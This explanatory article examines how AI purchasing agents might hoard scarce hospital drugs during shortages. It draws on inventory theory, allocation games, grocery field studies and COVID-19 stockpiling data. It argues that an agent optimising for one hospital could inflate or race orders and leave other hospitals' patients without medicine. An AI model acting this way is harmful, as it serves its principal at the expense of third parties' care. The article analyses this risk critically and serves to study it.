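# AI purchasing agents and hoarding in medicine shortages

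## How hospitals buy medicines and what a purchasing agent does

A purchasing agent is software that decides what an organization orders and places the orders with little or no human approval, though in older pharmacy writing the phrase means a member of staff. In a hospital, its work is mostly routine, keeping the shelves full and paying as little as possible. During a shortage, however, an agent that does this job well for one hospital may take vials that patients elsewhere need. The safety problem is to keep the hospital supplied without depriving those patients. Almost all the evidence on how hospitals order during shortages concerns human staff, called "buyers" here, so any conclusion about agents is partly an extrapolation.

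Suppose a hospital uses 10 vials a day of a cheap generic chemotherapy drug, holds 120 vials, and normally orders 70 a week. Its agent reads a notice that inspectors have found contamination at one of the few factories making the drug. No one has declared a shortage. The factory might clean the line and restart in two weeks, or stay shut for a year. The agent can order the usual 70 vials, or order 600 before other hospitals have read the notice.

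Days on hand is the hospital's stock divided by its normal daily use, and here it is 12 days. Fill rate is the share of an order that the buyer receives. If the hospital orders 600 vials and the wholesaler ships 150, the fill rate is 25%.

The numbers are invented, but hospitals do face this choice. In July 2026 the medical news outlet AJMC (2026) reported a shortage of ifosfamide, a decades-old generic used in a common drug combination for relapsed lymphoma. The first sign of trouble is ambiguous in practice too. Fox and McLaughlin (2018) explain in the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists' *ASHP guidelines on managing drug product shortages* that the chain from raw material to finished product may contain several months' supply, so some problems never reach a hospital. But a health-system pharmacist argues in the Pharmacy Times column *better and faster hoarding wins* that buyers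 who react slowly end up with no access to important drugs.

### From the factory to the hospital shelf

The drug in the example is a generic sterile injectable. Generic means that it is off patent, so any company with regulatory approval may make it. The active ingredient often comes from abroad. In 2018, 88% of the sites making active ingredients for the US market were overseas, according to *Drug Shortages* (2019), a report by a task force led by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A plant then turns the ingredient into a finished product and fills the vials. Filling is the delicate stage. The line has to be sterile because an injected drug may go straight into the blood, whereas the gut destroys most of the germs in a swallowed pill. Wosińska and Frank (2023), in *Federal Policies to Address Persistent Generic Drug Shortages*, describe single lines that switch among as many as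 20 to 30 products in a year. Many lines already run around the clock, so making more of one drug means postponing another.

The vials go from the factory to a wholesaler. Three companies handle about 90% of US wholesale drug distribution, and a hospital contracts with one of them. The hospital orders through the wholesaler's portal and relies on just-in-time deliveries, so it doesn't have to pay for a large storeroom. Hospitals rarely buy straight from the manufacturer, although some larger manufacturers switch to direct shipping during a shortage.

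A separate company, called a group purchasing organisation (GPO), negotiates prices and contracts on behalf of many hospitals. The three largest, Vizient, Premier and HealthTrust, have strong bargaining power because they represent hospitals with more than 80% of US beds. A typical GPO contract caps the manufacturer's price for one to three years but generally does not oblige anyone to buy, so the maker of a cheap injectable has no guaranteed sales. The wholesaler lists the contract price in its portal alongside other offers, and a hospital can take a cheaper one. Wosińska and Frank found that pharmacists say they will make the computer changes needed to switch products to save as little as $5,000.

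### Why cheap injectables run short

In most markets, a supply failure corrects itself because the price rises and existing or new producers make more. The FDA task force examined why this does not happen with old generics. Its economists studied 163 drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017 and found that 62% did so after manufacturing or product quality problems. Unexpected demand accounted for 12% and natural disasters for 5%. The injectables in the sample had a median price of $11.05 per injection in the year before they ran short.

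The task force links the quality failures to the low prices. Buyers usually can't tell which factory made a vial or how well that factory runs, so they choose on price, and a company that invests in better equipment earns nothing extra for it. Payment rules also encourage hospitals to buy cheaper drugs. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, makes one bundled payment for an inpatient stay, drugs included, so a hospital gains by spending less on them. When margins get thin enough, a manufacturer may leave the market. In an interview about the cancer drugs cisplatin and carboplatin for *Why There's a Shortage of Chemotherapy Drugs* (Greenwood, 2026), Stefan Scholtes, a professor of health management, notes that a company running low on capital can switch its production line to a drug with a higher margin.

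Few other manufacturers can make up a shortfall. Wosińska and Frank estimate that about 20% of generic injectable molecules have a single generic manufacturer. Drug plants typically operate above 80% of capacity, and moving a broad portfolio of injectables to another site can take a year or two. Getting permission to sell a drug is less of an obstacle than one might expect. In June 2019, companies were not using 61% of approved generic applications, which the task force interprets as a lack of interest in selling the drugs.

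US drug shortages have recently become fewer but longer. *US drug shortages have declined but now drag on*, a news report from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota research centre, gives figures from the US Pharmacopeia, a nonprofit scientific group. At the end of 2025, 75 drugs were in shortage, down from 98 a year earlier, and 71% of them were sterile injectables. The average shortage had lasted 5.3 years, up from about two in 2019, partly because only four shortages began in 2025, leaving mostly older ones in the average. Generic injectables in shortage cost $20 on average, compared with $169 for those in adequate supply. But in October 2026, *Cancer drug shortages worsen* (Jeffries, 2026) reported ASHP's finding that disruptions at Pfizer and higher demand were making cancer drugs scarcer.

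Hospitals have weak financial reasons to prevent shortages. Wosińska and Frank put the extra labour that shortages cause at about $66,000 per hospital per year. They compare this with an unpublished FDA estimate for a single 2011 shortage of the blood-pressure drug norepinephrine, which put the social cost of additional deaths at $13.7 billion, or over $2 million per hospital. Both figures should be treated with caution, but the second is more than 30 times the first. This gap helps explain why a hospital that won't pay a little more for a reliable manufacturer when supply is normal orders well above its expected needs once supply problems start.

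### Stockpiling, buffer stock and hoarding

Fox and McLaughlin treat stockpiling and hoarding as the same thing and advise hospitals to avoid it. Designers of a purchasing agent need to distinguish the two, because some extra stock helps everybody.

Stockpiling means holding more of a product than normal use requires, whether or not this harms anyone. Some hospitals reportedly carry extra protamine, a drug used in heart surgery, because they would lose highly profitable operations if they ran out. Buying the extra stock while supply is plentiful does not deprive other patients of the drug.

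A buffer stock is a reserve that a buyer or supplier builds up in normal times to cover a later interruption of supply. A group of US health systems started Civica, a nonprofit, to secure generic drugs. Its five-year contracts with manufacturers are for fixed quantities and include six months of inventory.

Hoarding means ordering or holding more than one's near-term need during an actual or feared shortage, so that others go without. The 600-vial order could be hoarding. Suppose the wholesaler's depot holds 1,200 vials and serves ten hospitals of the same size. Together they use 100 vials a day, so the depot can supply them for 12 days. If one hospital takes 600, the rest will last the other nine less than a week, while the first has more than two months' supply.

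Whether the order counts as hoarding therefore depends partly on things the agent may be unable to observe. It can calculate its own hospital's days on hand, but it may well lack information about the depot's stock or what the other nine hospitals are about to do. If the factory restarts within a fortnight, the same order may harm nobody and leave the hospital with expensive surplus vials.

Human buyers face the same uncertainty, and many respond by buying extra stock. "We all do it," the Pharmacy Times columnist writes of hoarding, but adds that hoarding at the first hint of trouble can use up the supply and create the shortage buyers fear. Wosińska's *Drug shortages* (Brookings, 2024) makes a similar point about early-warning systems, saying that hospitals respond to a warning by stockpiling. She writes that uncertainty, low prices and easy returns encourage panic buying, as does the absence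 of supplier allocation, meaning limits that a manufacturer or wholesaler sets on how much each customer may buy.

Panic buying can do harm even after it stops. Wosińska and Frank explain that manufacturers expect sales to drop later, when hospitals use up their surplus stock, and so have less reason to expand production during the shortage.

### What the agent does

Fox and McLaughlin describe how human buyers handle a shortage. The pharmacy checks the details with manufacturers, distributors and the FDA. Staff count the drug everywhere it might be, including wards, clinics, dispensing cabinets and emergency carts, and compare the total with past use to estimate how long it will last. Then they look for other sources and substitute drugs.

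A purchasing agent runs much of this process as a loop. It reads stock levels and outside signals, forecasts use, chooses a supplier, places the order, records whether the delivery arrived, and starts again. *Flowr* (2026) presents a design for supermarket chains in which separate programs monitor stock and forecast demand, and an ordering agent combines their output with delivery times, minimum order sizes, prices and suppliers' records. Forecasting needs particular care in a shortage. Fox and McLaughlin distinguish a hospital's purchase history from its true use, and an agent that forecasts from purchases alone could mistake earlier panic buying for patients' needs.

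A fixed reorder rule is much simpler. The hospital in the example might order whenever its stock on hand and on order falls to 100 vials, buying enough to bring the total back to 170. More refined rules calculate the target from the average and spread of past use, the delivery time, and the cost of running out relative to the cost of holding stock. None of these rules uses the inspection notice as an input. On the morning the notice appears, the hospital has 120 vials in stock, so the 100-vial rule triggers no order.

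A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can read information, reason in words and issue instructions such as orders. When a language model helps place orders, the notice can change the order. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, compared a standard stocking rule with language models on 1,320 simulated ordering problems, some with synthetic demand and some with sales data from the clothing retailer H&M. They scored each method by its profit as a share of the profit from meeting all demand with nothing left over.

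In the hardest delivery setting, each order was equally likely to arrive after one, two or three periods or never to arrive. The rule scored 0.154 and the model Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.353, or 0.385 when it could also see the rule's recommendation and override it. Unlike the rule, the model could infer that an order had gone missing. But when demand varied randomly around a steady average and deliveries were reliable, the rule scored 0.802 and the model 0.653, partly because the model sometimes mistook random variation for a real shift in demand. These were simulations of ordinary retail, with no rival buyers and no patients, but both behaviors would matter in a pharmacy. Detecting a missing order would be useful, while mistaking random variation for a trend could turn a false alarm into a very large order.

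Software that only advises leaves the order to a person. Baek and colleagues compared this arrangement with a purchasing agent in a classroom experiment with 69 participants. When participants saw the model's recommendation and reasoning and then chose the quantity themselves, the average score was 0.534. When the model acted as a purchasing agent, placing the orders itself while participants could only offer guidance every four periods, the average was 0.464, about the same as for participants who had only the rule's recommendation.

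Many systems are close to that line. The *Flowr* design forwards a purchase order for transmission to the supplier and at the same time shows it to a human for review and approval. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) lists the safeguards companies place around language models in procurement, including rule-based approvals, escalation procedures and human sign-off. The consultancy Gartner (2026) expects hospitals to have supply rooms where cameras track the stock and AI starts the reorder with minimal human involvement. The forecast is about supply rooms in general and does not address how much freedom any hospital would give an agent over a scarce cancer drug.

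### Serving one principal

The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, here usually one hospital or health system. What it means to serve a single principal is easiest to see in the quantity the agent tries to maximise. In Baek and colleagues' model the buyer earns a margin $p$ on each unit sold and pays a holding cost $h$ on each unit left over at the end of a period. Over $T$ periods the total is

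$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(p\, s_t - h\, I_{t+1}\right)$$

where $s_t$ is the number of units sold in period $t$ and $I_{t+1}$ is the stock carried into the next one. Read "patients treated" for "units sold" and this is a fair sketch of what a hospital would ask for. Other hospitals appear nowhere in it. If the 600-vial order leaves nine of them short, neither term changes. (Whether the order pays for the hospital that places it depends on $p$, $h$ and the supplier's response.) The agent needs no ill will toward anyone for this to go badly.

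A human buyer also works for one hospital, but may have read the professional guidelines and may know the pharmacist across town who will want to borrow vials next month. A language model may have learned some of these norms from its training text. Experiments are needed to find out whether it would still follow them when instructed never to run out. A hospital that wants its agent to follow them would do better to write them into the agent's instructions or limits.

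Whom the agent buys for also matters. If all ten hospitals around the depot belong to one health system and the agent buys for that system, a shortage at any of them lowers the agent's score, so sending 600 vials to a single site looks like a mistake. The score still doesn't count patients in the neighbouring health system.

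## Why over-ordering can pay for one hospital

The hospital that has read the inspection notice can order 70 vials or 600. If it considers only its own patients, the best quantity depends on the harm from being a vial short and the expense of having one too many. Being a vial short may mean a delayed treatment, a more expensive substitute or a purchase from a speculator. An extra vial costs its purchase price plus some storage, minus whatever the hospital can get back. With a cheap generic, being short is far worse, so standard inventory theory recommends a large stock.

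### The standard stocking rule

The newsvendor rule gets its name from a seller who must buy the morning's papers before knowing how many customers will come. Let $C_u$ be the cost of being one vial short, $C_o$ the cost of one vial too many, and $D$ the number of vials that patients turn out to need. Suppose the hospital plans to hold $q$ vials and considers adding one. If demand exceeds $q$, the extra vial saves $C_u$. If it doesn't, the hospital loses $C_o$. The hospital should keep adding vials until the expected saving no longer exceeds the expected loss, which happens when

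$$P(D \le q) = \frac{C_u}{C_u + C_o}.$$

Suppose a missing vial costs the hospital $300 and a surplus one costs $3. The fraction is 300/303, or about 0.99, so the hospital should hold enough to meet demand in 99 cases out of 100. An extra vial is worth buying if there is more than about a 1% chance that someone will need it.

In normal times this leads to a modest reserve. If weekly demand averages 70 vials and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, covering 99% of weeks takes about 93 vials. A supply scare calls for a larger reserve because the stock may have to last much longer than a week. The hospital has 120 vials and uses 10 a day, so with 600 more it could go 72 days without a delivery. If it could buy nothing more until the factory restarted, the last of those 600 vials would be worth buying if there were more than a 1% chance of the factory staying shut beyond 72 days.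 After a contamination finding, few buyers would put the chance that low. In reality other factories would keep shipping some vials, which makes the last one less likely to be needed, but it is still worth buying unless the chance of needing it falls below 1%.

The made-up costs are not extreme. Most sterile injectables now in shortage cost less than $5 a unit, according to Pharmacy Times' *A Cup of Coffee or Lifesaving Drugs* (2025). Running short can cost far more. During the 2023 carboplatin shortage, the medical news outlet MDedge reported that a bottle normally available for $30 was selling for $185 on the gray market, where speculators resell drugs they bought in anticipation of a shortage. A week later the price was $345. A hospital buying at that price pays $315 extra. Even if it had to write off the full $30 on every unused bottle, the fraction would be 315/345, or 0.91. That counts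 only money, and putting a value on the patient's health would push the fraction closer to 1.

### When the supplier ships only part of each order

So far the hospital has received whatever it ordered. In a shortage, the wholesaler may use pro rata allocation, which divides the supply in proportion to current orders. Suppose the wholesaler has 100 vials and two customers, hospitals A and B, which need 60 each.

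| A orders | B orders | A receives | B receives | Unmet need | Idle vials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 20 (10 each) | 0 |
| 90 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 20 (all at B) | 0 |
| 120 | 60 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 26.7 (all at B) | 6.7 |
| 120 | 120 | 50 | 50 | 20 (10 each) | 0 |

By ordering 90, A gets everything it needs and B bears the whole shortage. Total unmet need is still 20 vials, but the harm to patients may well be greater, because a hospital that is 20 vials short has to postpone more urgent treatments than one that is 10 short.

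If A orders 120 vials, it gets 6.7 more than it needs, while B is 26.7 short. Over-ordering can therefore both shift the shortage onto another hospital and leave vials unused. If A lent B its spare vials, every vial would reach a patient, but B would still be 20 short while A had all it needed.

In practice, hospital B is often small. Marta Wosińska, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, told a US Senate committee in *Responses to Questions for the Record for Dr. Wosińska* (2025) that independent rural providers often have no dedicated supply-chain staff, little money for inventory and none of a large system's purchasing power. Large systems can monitor stock and predict shortages with software that small clinics struggle to afford. She expects those clinics to remain "last in line" even if they get such tools, because they will always lag behind.

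B could also raise its own order. If B orders $b$ vials and A orders $a$, A receives $100a/(a+b)$, which equals 60 when $a = 1.5b$. Each hospital's best reply is therefore to order 1.5 times as much as the other. If they take turns adjusting, orders go from 60 to 90, then 135, then about 203, and the seventh increase takes them past 1,000, though each hospital still needs only 60. When inflated orders cost nothing, only a cap stops the increases. Once both hospitals reach the cap, each receives 50 vials, the same as if neither had inflated its order.

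Lariviere and Cachon (1999), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*, found the same problem in a more general model. Under pro rata allocation there may be no Nash equilibrium, meaning no set of orders in which every buyer is already making its best reply to the others. A buyer can then justify any order above its true need, however large. (They also found that another rule, uniform allocation, leads buyers to order just what they want.)

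### Shortage gaming

Shortage gaming means inflating an order because the buyer expects to receive only part of it. The classic analysis is *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997), which models identical retailers ordering from a manufacturer without knowing how much it will produce. If output falls short of total orders, the manufacturer divides it among the retailers in proportion to their orders. Unlike the two-hospital example, this model includes the risk that production is higher than expected, in which case a retailer that padded its order receives all of it and has to pay for the surplus.

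The retailers still order more than the newsvendor quantity. To see why, let $z$ be one retailer's order, $Q$ the total of all orders and $s$ the manufacturer's output. $\Phi$ is the probability distribution of the retailer's demand and $F$ that of output. When the retailer raises its order slightly, its expected cost changes at the rate

$$\int_0^{Q}\left[-C_u+(C_u+C_o)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{sz}{Q}\right)\right]\frac{s(Q-z)}{Q^2}\,dF(s)\;+\;\left[1-F(Q)\right]\left[-C_u+(C_u+C_o)\,\Phi(z)\right].$$

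The integral covers the cases where output falls short, and the last term covers those where everyone receives a full order. Suppose the retailer orders exactly the newsvendor quantity. The last term is then zero, because one more unit just breaks even at that quantity. When output falls short, the retailer receives only $sz/Q$, which is less than it wanted, so another unit would be worth more than it costs. The integral is therefore negative, and a slightly larger order lowers the expected cost. Every retailer faces the same calculation, so in equilibrium they all order too much.

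Over-ordering doesn't require panic or poor judgment. Lee and colleagues argue that fully rational buyers also produce wild swings in orders, which earlier work had put down partly to people misreading their situation. They argue that companies would do better to change the rules of ordering than to retrain the staff. The argument also applies to software, because a purchasing agent that optimises perfectly for one hospital would still inflate its orders under these rules.

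The three researchers give examples from the computer industry in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, a companion article from the same year. In the 1980s, buyers who expected a shortage of memory chips placed duplicate orders with several suppliers, bought from the first to deliver and cancelled the rest. When Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer, orders surged and managers couldn't tell how much of the increase reflected real demand. Many resellers cancelled their orders once the rationing ended. Excess inventory and unneeded capacity cost the company millions of dollars.

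Inflated orders could conceivably do some good. Lariviere and Cachon's *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999) presents another model, in which a supplier may build more capacity under a rule that buyers can game than under one that makes them order honestly. This seems unlikely to help with cheap injectables, because margins are thin and a manufacturer misled by phantom orders has good reason to ignore the next surge.

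Laboratory experiments suggest that people over-order less than theory predicts. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Capacity Allocation Games with the Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Chen, Su and Zhao had paid participants play two retailers under pro rata allocation, and found that they over-ordered substantially less than in the Nash equilibrium. But when demand is uncertain, people also order honestly less often than the theory predicts, according to Chen and Zhao (2015), in *Decision Bias in Capacity Allocation Games with Uncertain Demand*. In the experiments reported in *Cognitive hierarchy in capacity allocation games* (2018), orders tended to rise as the group of buyers became more strategically sophisticated. A buyer's own profit first rose with its skill at strategic reasoning and then fell, perhaps because the most elaborate reasoners expected more over-ordering than took place.

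The participants in these experiments were all people. A purchasing agent could work through the 60, 90, 135 sequence instantly, whereas a busy pharmacist might never start on it. Replacing human buyers with agents could therefore bring orders closer to the theoretical prediction, which would hurt hospitals that still order honestly. No one can infer the size of this effect from these experiments.

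### A shortage without lost supply

Over-ordering can also create a shortage when no factory has failed and patients need no more of a drug than before. Suppose every hospital normally holds four weeks of stock and, after a rumour, decides to hold eight. If factories can produce 10% more than patients use, each week of production adds a tenth of a week's supply to hospital stocks, so the extra four weeks of stock take 40 weeks to build up.

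In the first week each hospital orders five weeks' worth of the drug, one to replace what it used and four to build up stock. Factories ship 1.1 weeks' worth, so the average fill rate is 22%. If the wholesalers divide this supply evenly, every patient still gets treated. But a buyer who sees a 22% fill rate will probably conclude that the rumour was true.

The division may well be uneven. Suppose half the hospitals react at once and their orders absorb all production until they have their eight weeks of stock. This takes a little over three weeks, during which the other half receive nothing and their stock falls from four weeks' worth to less than five days' worth. A hospital that started with only three weeks' worth would have run out.

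The best field evidence of buyers behaving this way comes from groceries. Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, studied 73 stores of a Chinese supermarket chain that order daily from a shared warehouse. The warehouse fills orders in the sequence it receives them, almost always in full or not at all. A store gains nothing by padding its order, because it has to store the excess if the order is filled, but it does gain by ordering early. On days when the warehouse's stock of an item was in its lowest tenth, the warehouse filled only 36% of orders, compared with 95% otherwise. Stores were 31% more likely to order the item on those days. The study controlled for sales and prices, including those of the following week, and the pattern remained.

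Two store managers readily confirmed in interviews that their staff ordered more when the warehouse ran low. They did not consider this antisocial, and thought it would be negligent not to monitor the warehouse's stock. Curtis Haas, the hospital pharmacy director who wrote the Pharmacy Times column on hoarding, is more uneasy about this practice. During a shortage of the blood thinner heparin, a major medical center in the US Northeast was discussing whether to cancel heart operations. Haas's health system had plenty of heparin because his staff had stocked up months earlier, when swine flu broke out in China. He writes that they had done their job, "perhaps to the detriment of others."

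Bray and colleagues liken such episodes to bank runs and model how one starts. In their model, stores share a warehouse that will receive no more stock, and the product goes out of fashion on an unknown date. For a medicine, that date could be the day the factory restarts and surplus vials lose their value. Suppose each hospital uses 10 vials a day, faces the same $300 and $3 costs, and expects the disruption to last two weeks on average but possibly much longer. Each would want about 650 vials on its shelf. With enough hospitals sharing a depot, the model has an equilibrium in which they all order normally until the depot holds just enough to give everyone that amount, then all order at once and empty it. For ten such hospitals, the run would start with about 6,500 vials in the depot, more than two months' supply. In the real stores, orders sped up as stock fell rather than arriving all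 at once.

### What encourages panic buying

Wosińska's four conditions for panic buying are uncertainty, low prices, easy returns and a lack of allocation limits. Each fits the newsvendor rule. Uncertainty about when supply will recover raises the chance that the hospital will need the last vial it buys. A low price reduces the hospital's loss if that vial goes unused. If a surplus vial cost the hospital $300, as much as a missing one, the fraction would fall from 0.99 to 0.5, and the hospital would stock only for typical demand.

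Returns reduce the loss further, though manufacturers differ in what they allow. Under its *Seller's Return Goods Policy for Generic Products* (2026), the generic drug maker Teva credits buyers for unopened products for up to a year after they expire, at the purchase price or the current price, whichever is lower. Teva does not take back unexpired overstock, and the buyer pays for shipping. American Regent (2019) let wholesalers return overstock for 50% credit. If a hospital could recover half the price of a $3 vial, an extra one would be worth buying at a 0.5% chance of needing it instead of 1%.

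Allocation limits work differently, by preventing the supplier from shipping the 600 vials no matter how many the hospital wants to hold. But if the supplier sets limits in proportion to current orders, hospitals A and B again have a reason to race to order more.

Lee and colleagues list much the same causes, including free returns, unrestricted orders and ignorance of the supplier's situation. One of their remedies is a contract that gradually removes the buyer's freedom to change its order. The buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. Four weeks later it may revise the forecast by up to 30%, and after another four weeks by up to 15%, when the forecast becomes a binding order. This would stop a hospital from raising its order from 70 vials to 600 on the morning of a notice, but it would also stop a hospital from doing so because it suddenly had more patients to treat.

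### How far the prisoner's dilemma fits

Pharmacy Times reported that Eric Tichy, who heads supply chain management at the Mayo Clinic, told a pharmacists' conference in December 2025 that health systems' behavior during disruptions is a "classic prisoner's dilemma". In that game, each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but when both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

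The two-hospital example doesn't quite meet this definition, because if both hospitals inflate their orders equally, each receives 50 vials, the same as when both order honestly. They end up worse off only if inflating an order has a cost of its own. Suppose inflating costs a hospital $100 in staff time and the risk of unwanted stock, and each missing vial costs $300 as before.

| | B orders 60 | B orders 90 |
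|---|---|---|
| **A orders 60** | A loses $3,000, B loses $3,000 | A loses $6,000, B loses $100 |
| **A orders 90** | A loses $100, B loses $6,000 | A loses $3,100, B loses $3,100 |

Hospitals A and B now face a prisoner's dilemma. Each saves $2,900 by inflating its order, whatever the other does, but if both inflate their orders, each loses $100 more than if neither does.

The comparison fails when there is no real shortage. If the inspection notice is a false alarm and the other hospitals order normally, the wholesaler can fill every order, and a hospital that buys 600 vials has spent money on surplus stock. Each hospital then does best to order normally if the others do, and hoards only because it fears that they won't. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and reliable information can solve it. Lee and colleagues make a similar distinction. They expect that a supplier can prevent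 some gaming over imaginary shortages by sharing its production and inventory data, but say this won't resolve the competition for supply in a real one. Haas ends his column by promising to stop hoarding if his readers promise too. That offer might work in an assurance game if people believed it, but in the table above, each hospital would gain by making the promise and breaking it. A buyer reading the first notice can't tell which of these situations it is in.

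Hospitals that share a wholesaler will meet again in the next shortage, which can also make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose A and B order honestly until one inflates its order, after which both do so in every later shortage. By cheating first, A saves $2,900 now and loses $100 in each shortage that follows. At these amounts, the threat deters A only if each shortage has at least a 97% chance of being followed by another like it. Refusing to lend vials to a hospital that over-ordered would be a stronger threat, but B would first have to find out who did it, and a low fill rate doesn't reveal that. Repeated shortages can even encourage over-ordering if suppliers allocate by past sales. Cachon and Lariviere note in *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* that buyers can then influence their future allocations, and this gives a hospital a reason to buy more now.

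Even buyers with the same owner may still over-order. The 73 supermarkets in Bray and colleagues' study belong to one company and deal with the same warehouse every day, but the staff who place the orders earn bonuses that depend partly on how often their own products run out. A health system that scored its purchasing agent separately on each hospital's stockouts would create the same incentive.

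Limited storage space prevents some stockpiling. A hospital can fit 600 small vials into a cupboard, but saline bags are so bulky, and hospitals use so many, that stockpiling them may be impractical, according to the Brookings analysis. But space limits only how much a hospital can receive. A hospital that orders 1,000 vials expecting to get 60 needs room for only 60, so limited storage does little to prevent shortage gaming.

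Expiry dates limit how much a hospital can sensibly hold. If the drug keeps for a year, a hospital using 10 vials a day can use at most 3,650 before they expire, and any more would be wasted. The order for 600 is far below this limit. Where the manufacturer gives credit for expired stock, even wasted vials cost the hospital little, although the credit doesn't help patients elsewhere who went without them.

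## Masks and hospital medicines in the first months of COVID-19

In March 2020, thousands of hospitals faced something like the 600-vial decision at the same time. Patients on ventilators need sedatives, painkillers and sometimes paralytics, which relax the muscles so a breathing tube can go in. No one knew how many such patients would come, or to which cities. Buyers also knew little about supply. In February, the FDA had announced the first drug shortage caused by the virus but declined to name the drug or its manufacturer.

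Vizient recorded 51% more demand in March for six sedatives and anesthetics, according to FDAnews' *Drugs Used With Ventilators Now in Short Supply*, and by March 24 the fill rate had dropped from 100% to 63%. But in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Next potential coronavirus shortage*, published on April 10, 2020, an expert at Premier said that no hospital had so far reported being unable to ventilate a patient for lack of these drugs. The buyers were also all people in this case, and many hospitals were buying for patients they did not have yet.

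### How much hospitals bought, and when

*Stockpiling at the Onset of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Park, Carson and colleagues, 2024) tested whether US hospitals had stockpiled medicines. It used national data from the company IQVIA on sales to hospitals, clinics, federal facilities and long-term care homes from January 2018 to September 2020. The monthly estimates are in the 2021 preprint, *Stockpiling Medicines at the Onset of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Park, Tucker and colleagues; Tucker and Carson are the same person), and may differ slightly from the published figures.

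The researchers compared sales of 56 drugs used to treat COVID-19 patients with sales of 58 control drugs from the same or similar categories that had no such use, counting injected and oral forms of a drug separately. Total sales would have been misleading, because hospitals were cancelling routine operations just as COVID-19 patients arrived. Paralytics, for example, are used both on ventilated patients and in hernia repairs. The table gives average sales in each month of 2020 relative to the same months before the pandemic.

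| Month in 2020 | COVID-19 drugs | Control drugs |
|---|---|---|
| March | +35% | +1% |
| April | +22% | −20% |
| May | −15% | −21% |
| June | −11% | −20% |
| July | −3% | −13% |
| August | −3% | −11% |
| September | −4% | −3% |

To estimate how much of the buying was for COVID-19, the study uses a method called difference-in-differences. It assumes that without COVID-19 patients, sales of both groups would have moved in parallel, as they had for the previous 26 months. Leaving out the adjustments for season, type of buyer and number of producers, the model is

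$$\ln Y = \alpha + \beta_1\,\mathrm{Post} + \beta_2\,(\mathrm{Covid}\times\mathrm{Post}),$$

where $Y$ is units sold, $\mathrm{Post}$ equals 1 from March 2020 onward, and $\mathrm{Covid}$ equals 1 for a COVID-19 drug. The estimate of $\beta_1$ is −0.156, so sales of control drugs fell to $e^{-0.156}$, or 85.6%, of their earlier level. The estimate of $\beta_2$ is 0.137, which puts the COVID-19 drugs at $e^{-0.156+0.137}$, or 98.1%. The difference, about 12.6% of normal monthly sales, is the average extra buying for COVID-19 over the seven months.

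Almost all of the extra buying came in March and April, when it amounted to 35.7% and 38.9% of a normal month's sales, or about three-quarters of a month's supply in total. From May to September, no month's estimate differed significantly from zero, even though the number of COVID-19 patients in US hospitals rose again over the summer.

Of the 56 drugs, 37 never went into shortage, yet their sales rose and fell in the same way as the others', so a lack of stock alone doesn't explain the drop in May. Doctors may also have given up on treatments that didn't work, but that can't explain the drop in sales of paralytics and sedatives, which ventilated patients needed throughout. In April, sales of paralytics were more than four times the level that the control drugs' trend would imply.

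Shortages of 11 of the drugs began during the pandemic, mostly in April. Sales of these drugs that month were about 2.4 times what the control drugs' trend would imply, and the FDA's shortage database listed demand as the cause of the shortages. So hospitals received far more of these drugs than usual and still had shortages. Some of the unfilled orders may have been shortage gaming, but the sales data can't show this because they record only what suppliers shipped.

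Hospitals could not stock up freely on six other drugs, which were opioid painkillers such as fentanyl and morphine. The US Drug Enforcement Administration limits production of these drugs because they are addictive. Hospitals get a monthly allotment based on past use, and wholesalers watch for unusually large orders. Sales of the opioids rose too, but stayed between about 25% and 50% above the control drugs' trend in every month through September. Park and colleagues argue that sales of the other COVID-19 drugs would have looked like this if nobody had stockpiled.

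Sedatives are the closest comparison for the painkillers because the same ventilated patients need both. The study's estimates imply that over the seven months, painkiller sales were about 38% above the control drugs' trend and sedative sales about 33% above it. The totals are similar, but hospitals bought the sedatives mostly in March and April, which suggests they were mostly buying early rather than buying extra. The comparison is imperfect because five of the six painkillers were in shortage both before and during the pandemic, so scarcity itself may have spread out the sales, and because the government raised production quotas for three of the active ingredients by 15% in April.

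### Whether this was hoarding

The study makes a good case that hospitals stockpiled, meaning that they bought medicines before they needed them. Hoarding also requires that others go without, and national totals can't show whether that happened. A vial sold in March might have gone to a full intensive care unit in Queens or to a storeroom in a state with almost no cases. The researchers had no figures on any hospital's stock, and they acknowledge that they can't explain how stockpiling varied between hospitals or regions.

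The early orders may have been reasonable even though sales later fell. Suppose a hospital expected 100 ventilated patients in April and bought drugs for all of them, but had only 20. It would have five times what it needed and buy nothing for months, which would produce the pattern in the table. The forecast was wrong, but a careful pharmacist might have made it after watching hospitals in northern Italy fill up. A hospital pharmacist who co-wrote the study reports that hospitals ordered according to the number of positive tests in their area, without waiting for patients to be admitted.

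International data give some reason to doubt that buyers were following local forecasts. *Changes in Purchases for Intensive Care Medicines During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Callaway Kim, Tadrous and colleagues, 2021) examined hospital purchases of 69 drugs in about 40 countries. Purchases were 23.6% higher in March 2020 than a year earlier, then 10.3% lower from April to August, although reported infections did not peak until July and August. Differences between countries seemed unrelated to expected demand or to their health systems. If hospitals had been preparing for the patients they were likely to get, the worst-hit countries should have bought the most. But in March 2020 nobody knew which countries those would be, so reasonable caution could also have led hospitals everywhere to buy at once.

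*Utilization of antidepressants, anxiolytics, and hypnotics during the COVID-19 pandemic* notes that several broader studies of medicine buying also investigated hoarding but could not separate it from stockpiling for legitimate reasons. To do so for hospitals, researchers would need each hospital's stock, its forecast on the day it ordered, and the unfilled needs of other hospitals at the time. Purchasing software could at least preserve the forecasts. If an AI purchasing agent had to record the forecast behind every order, an auditor could later distinguish an order based on a bad forecast from one that no forecast supported.

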